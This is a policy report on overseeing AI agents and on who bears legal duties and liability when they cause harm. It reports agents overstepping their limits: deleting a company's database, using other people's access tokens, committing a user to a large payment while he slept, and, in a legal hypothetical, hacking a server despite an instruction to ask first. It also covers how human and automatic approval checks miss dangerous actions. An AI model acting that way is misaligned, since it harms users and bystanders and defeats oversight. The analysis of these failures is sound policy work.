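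Skill in Python made a measurable difference, but experience with AI agents did not. Beginners in Python resolved 16.7% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent 10.8 minutes on average on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

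Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not be enough for effective oversight. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Such an interface could make matters worse for a company that wants to show a human was in charge, because users would approve the agent's work more confidently without checking it more accurately.

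### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose an employee's agents make 300 requests a day, and each takes 20 seconds to read and judge. Reviewing them all would take 100 minutes. If the employer allows only 25 minutes, the employee has five seconds for each request.

Suppose also that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. At 20 seconds per request, the employee spends more than five and a half hours reviewing for every dangerous one. If the employee catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, each catch takes about 41 hours of reviewing. Few employers would knowingly pay for that, so employees will predictably hurry or switch the requests off.

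One answer is to ask people for approval less often. In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default in Claude Code, with a separate AI check that allows or blocks each risky action. This check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. OpenAI's version stops for human approval about 200 times less often than manual review, according to Trębacz and colleagues. At that rate, the employee's 300 requests a day would fall to one or two, and spending ten minutes on each would take about 15 minutes a day.

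Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, one missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. It often recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Automatic review also changes what users can fairly be held responsible for, because they cannot judge a request that the software approved without showing it to them.

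### Answering for the terms

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that users can remain answerable without controlling each step. They describe the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving every message would defeat the point of using an agent, so she instead sets its purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh and when it must ask her. These terms are broader than a mandate for a single purchase. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises them.

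If the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person, the question is whether the user's terms protected confidentiality and whether she inspected the agent's work often enough. She has to explain and justify her choices even if she wasn't at fault. Baum and colleagues distinguish this duty from blame, so it is close to what this report calls accountability.

This is a better basis for responsibility than a series of approvals, because she had time to think about the terms. But it is demanding for an ordinary consumer, who may not foresee what an agent could do with an email account. Baum and colleagues recognise that the organisation deploying the agent also has a duty to assign a competent overseer, and that the provider has a duty to supply a system that someone can oversee. They conclude that the deployment should wait if nobody can make the agent overseeable.

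### Responsibility that moves with autonomy

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, proposes shifting liability from users to developers as agents become more autonomous. At levels 1 and 2 of its five-level scale, agents do narrow tasks under close supervision, and most liability stays with the user. At level 5, agents decide and act with little human involvement, and developers carry more of the liability. Developers include the company that trained the model, and the brief suggests that an injured person should often be able to hold all the developers involved jointly responsible.

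The brief is inconsistent about level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to move away from the user at that level, but its main text treats the user as still in charge. The inconsistency matters because many disputes will involve level 3 agents, which do most of the work and ask for approval at important points.

The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four regulators, describes a similar range in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The last column shows what each level implies for the user:

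| Level | What the system does | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out one request, such as summarising a document | What to do with the result |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes the next | Whether to act |
| Operator | Completes a limited job, such as an expense claim | Whether to authorise the job |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting | High-impact decisions |
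| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions and manages resources with little help | Perhaps only a budget and an off-switch |

In March 2026 the DRCF considered the top two levels mostly theoretical. That judgement was soon out of date. By August, according to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro was leaving research agents to work overnight.

The regulators do not use the levels to divide liability. They say that an agent's autonomy does not reduce an organisation's responsibility to obey the law, and that clear thresholds should determine when an agent needs human approval. They also warn that users may find it hard to follow an agent that compares offers, accepts terms and pays almost instantly.

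Both scales are hard to apply in practice because one product can occupy several levels. A Claude Code user can approve every command in the morning and switch off the checks in the afternoon. Someone other than the user may also choose the level. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made automatic review the default for all 550 of its employees. A liability rule based on autonomy therefore has to depend on both the settings in force when the harm occurred and who chose them. Interface's division into developers and users doesn't account for who chose the settings, since it groups a company that picks a highly autonomous agent with an employee who has to use it.

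### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Interface bases its proposal on UK law for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for the way a vehicle drives itself. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under a 2018 law, the insurer promptly compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. If the car needs to hand back control, the person must get adequate time or warning.

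The principle that liability should follow control carries over well to agents. So does the handover rule, which would rule out blaming an employee for a decision that allowed five seconds. Other parts carry over badly:

- **Approval before use.** A self-driving car needs official authorisation before it can use British roads. Agents have no equivalent, so users have more reason to choose carefully and developers have more to explain.
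- **The task.** Driving is complicated, but it is one activity. An agent may write code at noon and negotiate a contract at one.
- **The controls.** Steering and braking show who is driving. Interface concedes that nobody has defined the equivalents for agents.
- **The user's additions.** A passenger can't give a car new abilities on the way to work, but a user can hand an agent a password, a payment card or access to a company's database.

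The last difference matters most for liability. A car's developer knows roughly what the car can do, while an agent's developer may not know what the user has connected to it. The law is also a weak precedent because there was little evidence of how its rules worked in practice when Interface published its brief in April 2025. Self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads.

Interface also warns against moving too much liability away from users. If less control always meant less liability, a careless user could escape responsibility by choosing the most autonomous agent available. Interface therefore wants users to remain responsible for choosing carefully which agent they deploy.

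### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, asks what developers owe to users who are supposed to stay in control. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent Standard" for US injury law would require four things of an agent's design:

- It describes any high-risk action and gets the user's confirmation first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect other people, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
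- It shows its sources and its uncertainty when a user might rely on its advice.
- During long tasks, it checks that its work still matches the user's goals.
- It keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Yao applies the standard to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

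Heyneman had chosen the goal but not how the agent would achieve it. Yao compares this with hiring an independent contractor, whose methods the client is generally not responsible for, and argues that a general request for access shouldn't authorise a five-figure payment. The developer might be liable if the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step. Heyneman's share of the liability would grow if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments.

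The standard's main attraction is that a court could check whether these features existed without assessing the model. But a feature can exist without working. Anthropic's testers had a confirmation step, and 86% of them still approved the dangerous command. Yao acknowledges that users may grow used to confirmations and that nobody has tested the standard against court decisions or people's ordinary behaviour. The standard would be stronger if developers also had to measure how many planted errors their users catch.

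### Users who remove the safeguards

Some people will object that users who deliberately switch off a safeguard should be responsible for the result. A person who read a clear warning, could have used a safer mode and chose to skip every check for convenience seems to meet all four conditions. Making the developer pay would also raise prices for careful users.

Yao accepts much of this. A choice that was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk could increase the user's share of the fault or give the developer a defence. But it would not cover everything the agent did afterwards. For example, a user who allowed an agent to "send replies autonomously" would not have allowed it to publish false accusations about someone.

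The objection is weaker if the safeguard was close to unusable. A developer whose safeguard asks users 300 questions a day can predict that they will turn it off, and shouldn't benefit when they do. Once users have the option of automatic review, which blocks most dangerous commands and rarely interrupts, switching off all protection is harder to excuse. But the user must have made that choice, which isn't true of an employee working under an employer's settings or a customer whose default changed in an update.

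Users can accept risks only for themselves. If an employee turns off an agent's checks and the agent deletes a colleague's files, the employee's consent may affect how the employee, the employer and the developer share the loss, but it doesn't justify leaving the colleague to bear it.

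## Duties that current law and official guidance assign

As of December 2026, most of the binding duties to prevent harm from AI agents fall on the companies that train the largest models and, under older consumer and financial laws, on the businesses that deploy agents. Developers will have heavy duties in the European Union, but only for certain uses and not before December 2027. Shops and other platforms have almost no duties that concern agents. Other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive, cover compensation after harm occurs.

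### The roles in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act assigns duties in more detail than any other law covered here, but it uses "provider" for two kinds of company. One is the model provider, which provides a general-purpose AI model. The other offers an AI system under its own name, after developing it or having it developed, and is usually the developer. Deployers are business users, so a consumer shopping with an agent has no duties under the Act. The shop has none either, unless it provides or deploys AI itself.

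| Role | Main duties | Articles | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it | 53 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a system that interacts with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 50 | 2 August 2026 |
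| Provider of a high-risk system | Supply instructions and let people oversee and stop the system | 13 and 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign overseers and monitor the system | 26 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if its capabilities could cause EU-wide harm. The Act presumes this of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model's autonomy and use of tools can also determine whether it counts as having systemic risk, according to the European Commission's guidance on agents. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act started on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026).

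Amendments in July 2026 delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and set a start date of August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system already on the market by the December date is exempt until somebody substantially modifies it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. Agents change often, so their exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat a new model or an extra tool as a substantial modification.

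### Which agents are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including recruitment, education and the administration of justice. The Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *AI Act Update*.

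Neither the dental practice's glove-buying agent nor a coding agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's database falls within any of the eight areas. The classification is based on a system's purpose, even though the damage at PocketOS depended on what the agent could access. An agent that ranked the practice's job applicants would be high-risk, even if it could only produce a list.

### Oversight and information along the chain

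Suppose the practice buys a recruitment agent after the high-risk rules take effect. Article 14 requires the developer to design the agent so that the overseer can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the practice to assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits how many decisions one person may oversee, so the practice could appoint a well-trained overseer and still allow only five seconds for each approval.

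Information has to pass in both directions:

1. The model provider tells the developer what the model can do and where its limits are.
2. The developer gives the practice instructions that cover the agent's accuracy, its known risks and how to oversee it.
3. The practice monitors the agent. If it has reason to think the agent is dangerous, it suspends use and tells the developer and the authorities.

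The developer must also have written agreements with companies that supply tools or components for the system, so that it gets the information it needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt.

For an agent that is not high-risk, the Act's disclosure duties end at the developer. If the Act had applied to the PocketOS case, Anthropic would have had to tell Cursor about the model's limitations, which arguably included its tendency to use other people's access tokens. Cursor would not have had to tell PocketOS. The disclosure duties would not have involved Railway, which held the data.

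### How a business user becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a business takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The small dental practice could trigger the last of these by telling its general office agent to rank job applicants. It would then owe duties written for a software company, including technical documentation and risk management. The original developer would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would still have to cooperate and share information unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can therefore shift much of the legal burden onto the customer by ruling out those uses in its usage policy, even if it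 does nothing to enforce the policy.

A different test applies to general-purpose models. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that fine-tunes one becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Very few developers use nearly that much. But fine-tuning can remove a model's restraint with far less, so the threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is.

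The boundary between a model and a system is also unclear. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 papers and reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found that this ambiguity makes it hard to say who owes which duty. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Under these definitions, fine-tuning would change the model, while new tools or standing instructions would change only the system.

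Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that changes to the service may not have affected data already embedded in the model. A regulator can therefore impose a duty on a system that can be met only by changing the model.

The European Commission planned to issue guidelines during 2026 on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification of AI systems, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

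### Where the Act fits agents badly

The EU proposed the Act in 2021, before AI agents were widely used. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act rests on three assumptions: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a distinct role. The first two can fail as soon as a user connects an agent to a new tool.

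An Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran an office vending machine illustrates the problem. Claude stocked drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. An improved version did much better at Anthropic, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. No single output accounted for the failure, and success in one office did not predict success in another.

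Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's measures of performance suit agents poorly. Accuracy is easy to define for a system that labels X-rays, but it is hard to say what the correct output would be for an agent that runs a shop for a month. They also think that the oversight rules are unsuited to systems designed to work mostly without people, and that agents worsen the information gaps between model providers, developers and deployers.

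Their criticism of enforcement applies directly to companies that hold several roles. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU's AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so it would generally supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model and sold. If a start-up builds a similar agent on the same model, a national authority generally supervises the agent while the AI Office supervises the model. According to the Council of the EU, national authorities also keep some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions, regardless of who made the model. A warning about the start-up's agent might therefore reach an authority that cannot examine the model.

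These arguments concern the Act's design and can't yet draw on experience with the high-risk rules, because nobody has had to follow them. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it demands much more than the Act itself to prevent misuse. But the code is for model providers, so it does little about a developer who gives a well-tested model too much access.

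### Existing law in the United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its regulators are applying older laws instead. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) has four members, which regulate competition, finance, data protection and communications. On 30 October 2026 they set out in *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) how existing rules apply to personal agents. On 16 November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that bring these agents to market (DRCF, 2026).

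In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026), a commentator on digital government, quotes the letter's complaint that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". He also criticises ministers, saying he knows of no published government position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf, where a mistake could affect someone's benefits.

Most of the duties fall on the business that uses an agent. The competition regulator's guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, tells businesses to monitor their agents and fix problems quickly, for example by changing the prompts. It adds that if an agent does something illegal, "you will be responsible". The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing legal responsibility for breaches of consumer law on the business that deploys the agent, not on the company that designed or trained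 the model.

This gives customers somebody to complain to and businesses a reason to choose agents carefully. It works less well for faults a business can't see, especially if the business is too small to demand test results from its supplier.

Financial regulation can apply to the developers of AI agents as well as the firms that use them. In November the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. A developer may need permission once its agent moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) also reports that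 some agents will need permission at launch and others may need it later. Banks remain fully responsible for AI they buy in, and their senior managers are accountable for it. The FCA has left firms to decide whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all.

In October the data protection regulator made enquiries with the model providers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections, according to Neely (2026), in *AI agents*. It had found nobody in breach. The regulator also called for evidence to shape a statutory code on agents, and acknowledged that the way companies train foundation models makes it technically difficult to comply with current law.

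### Guidance for organisations that deploy agents

In April 2026 six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States issued joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Its central advice is to assume that an agent may behave unexpectedly. It advises organisations to start with low-risk tasks, give each agent only the access its work needs, and keep people in charge of actions with serious consequences. The agencies consider being able to contain and reverse mistakes more important than small gains in efficiency.

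This would have been good advice for PocketOS. Some of it also applies to the companies that design and sell agents, but the organisation that deploys an agent is responsible for most of the daily work, such as checking what access tokens can do.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, also burdens the deploying organisation most. It has four parts:

- assess the risks first, and limit what the agent can do and reach
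- make named people meaningfully accountable, with approval at important points
- use technical controls and tests throughout the agent's life
- tell users what the agent can do, and train them to use it responsibly.

Like CoSAI's framework, the second part covers how an organisation divides responsibility with its suppliers and among its own staff. CoSAI's framework also warns about people approving too readily. Both documents are voluntary, so they matter mainly to organisations that already want to be careful, or whose customers and insurers insist on it.

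### The United States

American rules aimed at AI safety fall mostly on model providers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

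SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Reportable incidents mostly involve physical injury or an increased risk of such a catastrophe. The PocketOS deletion would fall far below the threshold, and California officials decided that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet it.

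New York's RAISE Act puts similar duties on similar companies and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on agents' security and identity. NIST is not a regulator, so its standards will bind a company only if a law, a contract or a government buyer adopts them.

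The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before there is an agreed standard to audit against.

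Businesses that deploy agents still have to obey general consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission's position is that this law covers what a company's autonomous agents do, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*.

### Who must be able to halt an agent

Few of these rules specify who may stop an agent that is already running. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. Perez finds that US state laws require companies to report, assess or disclose, but don't give anyone the power to interrupt an agent.

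A stop button provides only the technical means to stop a system. Perez also asks who has authority to press it, what evidence justifies pressing it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. Giving everyone the power to stop a machine does not make anyone responsible for stopping it. In February 2026, a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and any of them could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody did until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later.

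Stopping an agent may also require more than one company to act. Hugging Face could shut the attackers out of its servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents from running. The company that runs an agent and the platform it acts on therefore both need to be able to halt it, and they need a way to reach each other quickly. In the PocketOS case, only an automatic stop such as Railway's delay would have been fast enough.

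Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. Two language models from different companies classified each incident under rules fixed in advance, and found no stop in about 80% of them. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for economic and informational harms, but mostly technical for agents. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, since a system that someone halts in time is less likely to appear in a collection of harms. The finding about agents is more useful because it suggests that a new legal power to stop them would achieve little unless companies also had to build the technical means.

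Perez proposes requiring companies to maintain a working stop at every point where an agent can be halted. Authorities could order the companies that supply the infrastructure to carry out an emergency stop, and would have a right to the evidence they need to decide whether to order one. Because stops can fail, Perez would also require backup arrangements that do not depend on AI.

A public power to stop AI can also be too blunt. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Full access did not return until 1 July. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific security finding. Anthropic argued the weakness was narrow and already known. Either way, a power designed for exports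 gave the company no clear standard to meet and no set process for challenging the order.

### Proposed duties and current rules

The table compares the duties proposed in earlier sections with the closest of these rules. "Absent" means none of the rules requires or recommends the measure for agents in general.

| Party | Proposed duty | Closest rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **To declare** | | | |
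| Model provider | Tell developers what the model can do and where it fails | EU AI Act, Article 53 | Binding |
| Model provider | Publish what safety tests found | SB 53, for the largest developers | Binding |
| Developer | List the agent's possible actions and how long it may run without a person | None. EU instructions for high-risk systems will come closest | Absent |
| Developer | Make the agent identify itself to websites | None. Article 50 protects people, not websites | Absent |
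| Platform | Publish rules that agents' software can read | None | Absent |
| Regulator | List forbidden actions in a form software can check | None | Absent |
| User | Record a mandate with the goods, ceiling and expiry | None. Only industry payment formats exist | Absent |
| **To build** | | | |
| Model provider | Test for serious risks and reduce them | Article 55, for models with systemic risk | Binding |
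| Model provider | Submit to outside audits | White House Accord | Voluntary |
| Model provider | Report serious incidents | Article 55 and SB 53 | Binding |
| Developer | Give the agent only the tools and access it needs | Six-agency guidance | Voluntary |
| Developer | Provide a way to stop the agent | Article 14, for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Platform | Delay deletions and help to reverse mistakes | None addressed to platforms | Absent |
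| Business user | Assign a competent overseer with authority to intervene | Singapore's framework now, Article 26 later for high-risk systems | Voluntary, then binding from December 2027 at the earliest |
| Business user | Monitor how the agent treats consumers | UK competition regulator's guidance | Voluntary, though the consumer law behind it is binding |
| Several parties | Give agents an identity that leads to a responsible person | NIST's work on standards | Voluntary |
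| Several parties | Share reports of near misses | None. Only a draft industry scheme exists | Absent |

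## Who pays when an AI action causes harm

A company can owe money to someone its agent has hurt even if it followed every rule on preventing harm. If it broke a rule, it can still end up paying nothing because the victim can't prove the case or has agreed to terms that limit the claim.

Liability matters most where there are few rules on preventing harm. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But few precedents establish who pays for harm a rogue agent causes, or how careful the companies that build AI have to be.

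### Four kinds of claim

A person or business that has lost money because of an agent can usually consider four kinds of claim:

- Negligence: the defendant owed the victim a duty to take care, fell short of it, and so caused a loss of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen.
- Defective product: a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the defect caused the harm.
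- Responsibility for the agent's acts: the agent was acting for the defendant, so the law treats what it did as the defendant's own act.
- Contract: the defendant broke a promise to the victim.

The table gives a rough guide to what a claimant would have to show against each party. The details differ between countries.

| Defendant | Negligence | Defective product | Agent's acts | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
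| Model provider | It trained, tested or documented the model carelessly, and its link to the victim was close enough to create a duty | The model was a defective part of the product | It ran the agent itself | It broke its terms, which are often with the developer and not the victim |
| Developer | It gave the agent too much access or too few checks | The agent was defective | The agent acted or spoke in its name | It broke its terms with the user |
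| Platform | It failed to guard against a danger it should have expected | It supplied a defective component, or presented the agent as its own | Rarely applies, since the agent acts for someone else | It broke its terms with its customer |
| User | They gave careless instructions or supervised badly | Applies only if they made the product or substantially changed it | The agent had their authority, or appeared to | They broke an agreement, for example with a shop |

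A contract claim is often the simplest, because the promise is in writing. But generally only the parties can enforce a contract, so it is little help to an outsider, as a 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal points out. The overview found no court case directly about the current kind of AI agent.

### An agent that breaks into a server

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) asked more than 20 members of the country's legal community how existing law would apply to AI agents. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) sets out their discussion, including a hypothetical case.

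Alice tells her AI assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document stored with a cloud company, whose service is down for maintenance. She has told the assistant to ask before doing anything sensitive. In its recorded reasoning, the assistant notes that it would normally ask, but that Alice is asleep and the class may fill up. It breaks into the cloud company's servers, which causes more downtime and makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers suffer identity theft.

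The cloud company and its customers would face a difficulty at every stage of a negligence claim:

1. **Duty.** The agent's developer had no dealings with them. A court might decide that a duty to these victims would amount to a duty to the whole world.
2. **Breach.** Nobody was obviously careless. Alice had added her own safeguard, and the cloud company had industry-standard security. It is also unclear how much testing and how many safeguards the law would expect of the model provider and the developer.
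3. **Causation.** The model's training, the developer's design and Alice's instructions all shaped what the agent did. Its recorded reasoning is useful evidence but may not match the process that produced the action.
4. **Foreseeability.** Few people would expect a booking assistant to hack a server.

Foreseeability is less of a problem than it looks, because courts generally ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. In IMDA's example, a company might not foresee that its trading agent would steal from other users' accounts, but it could foresee that the agent might cause financial losses. Some of the lawyers went further and suggested that, because everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, anyone who builds or uses one has accepted that risk. Without some limit, this argument would make almost any loss foreseeable, and the test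 would no longer restrict liability.

A company's own tests can make a harm foreseeable. Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 sometimes used other people's access tokens would help a claimant argue that the company could have foreseen an accident like the one at PocketOS. But Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage leading AI companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies on them to do so. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check companies' work before any harm occurs.

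English law takes a similar approach to negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a non-binding statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a developer or deployer could be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. The company is unlikely to be liable when a criminal misuses the system, unless the system was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. Professionals could be negligent for using an unsuitable model or for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have.

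### When everyone was careful

Under negligence law, the victim bears the loss if every party took reasonable care. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a defendant pays without proof of fault. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove careless testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the standards for these are still developing.

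IMDA's group disagreed about strict liability. Strict liability would spare victims from tracing fault through several companies, since one company could pay them first and then recover shares from the others. Critics feared that open-ended claims could discourage firms from deploying agents or entering some markets, and that the law would treat careful companies like careless ones. The concern about careful companies is only partly justified, because they should have fewer accidents to pay for.

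The group also discussed compromises, such as applying strict liability only to high-risk uses or only to consumer sales, capping damages, or limiting claims to victims one or two steps away from the defendant. Another approach borrows from the law on animals. In common-law countries, the owner of a domestic animal usually pays only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous, but the keeper of a wild animal may have to pay regardless. Solicitors Journal reports a suggestion that a predictable tool is like a domestic animal, while a highly autonomous agent with broad permissions is closer to a wild one. This distinction would at least give companies a reason to keep permissions narrow.

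### Treating the agent's act as someone's own

An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer was careful. In English law this rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't cover the acts of an AI tool, because a tool is not a person. Slaughter and May explain that it can still apply when an employee uses AI carelessly.

Courts have enforced contracts made by software even when the terms were very bad for one side. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a failure at a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange led one trading program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the trades were an obvious mistake. In 2020 Singapore's highest court rejected that argument. It held that the test was what the program's author knew when writing it, and the author had not known of the mistake. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable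 trader could have thought the trades were genuine.

If the dental practice's agent orders $2,000 of gloves instead of $200, the majority's test is hard to apply because nobody wrote code that fixed the quantity. Under the dissenting judge's test, the practice might not be bound by a wildly excessive order, but an order of ten times the usual amount could look like genuine stocking up. A US court would probably ask what authority the practice gave the agent, and whether the way the practice set it up made it appear to have more. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* describes such questions as unsettled.

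Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company would be bound by what its software signs and says, as it is with its human staff. Otherwise, companies could replace people with AI to escape responsibility for mistakes. The rule is attractive for outsiders because they can see which business they are dealing with. But it leaves the deployer to recover its losses from suppliers, which will be much harder for a dental practice than for an airline.

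### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is the largest change to liability law that affects agents. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. Rules from 1985 still apply to older products.

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. An agent's developer is therefore a manufacturer and must pay for harm that a defect causes, even if the developer was careful. A company that supplies a defective component is also liable, which should include the provider of the agent's model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can claim compensation from its importer or authorised representative. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers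 supply it outside a business, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes, and warnings can't make a defective product safe. A developer therefore can't protect itself just by warning users, as the developer in Alice's case did, that agents "may sometimes take unexpected actions".

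The victim still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, including any legal requirement to keep logs.
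- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause. The victim does not have to explain how the AI system works.

Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product. After the sale, manufacturers remain responsible for updates and other software within their control. But a developer doesn't take on responsibility for a third party's tool merely by making it technically possible to connect one, which matters for agents because users often add their own tools.

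The directive's main weakness is the short list of losses it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. Applied to agents, this gives:

| What the agent does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
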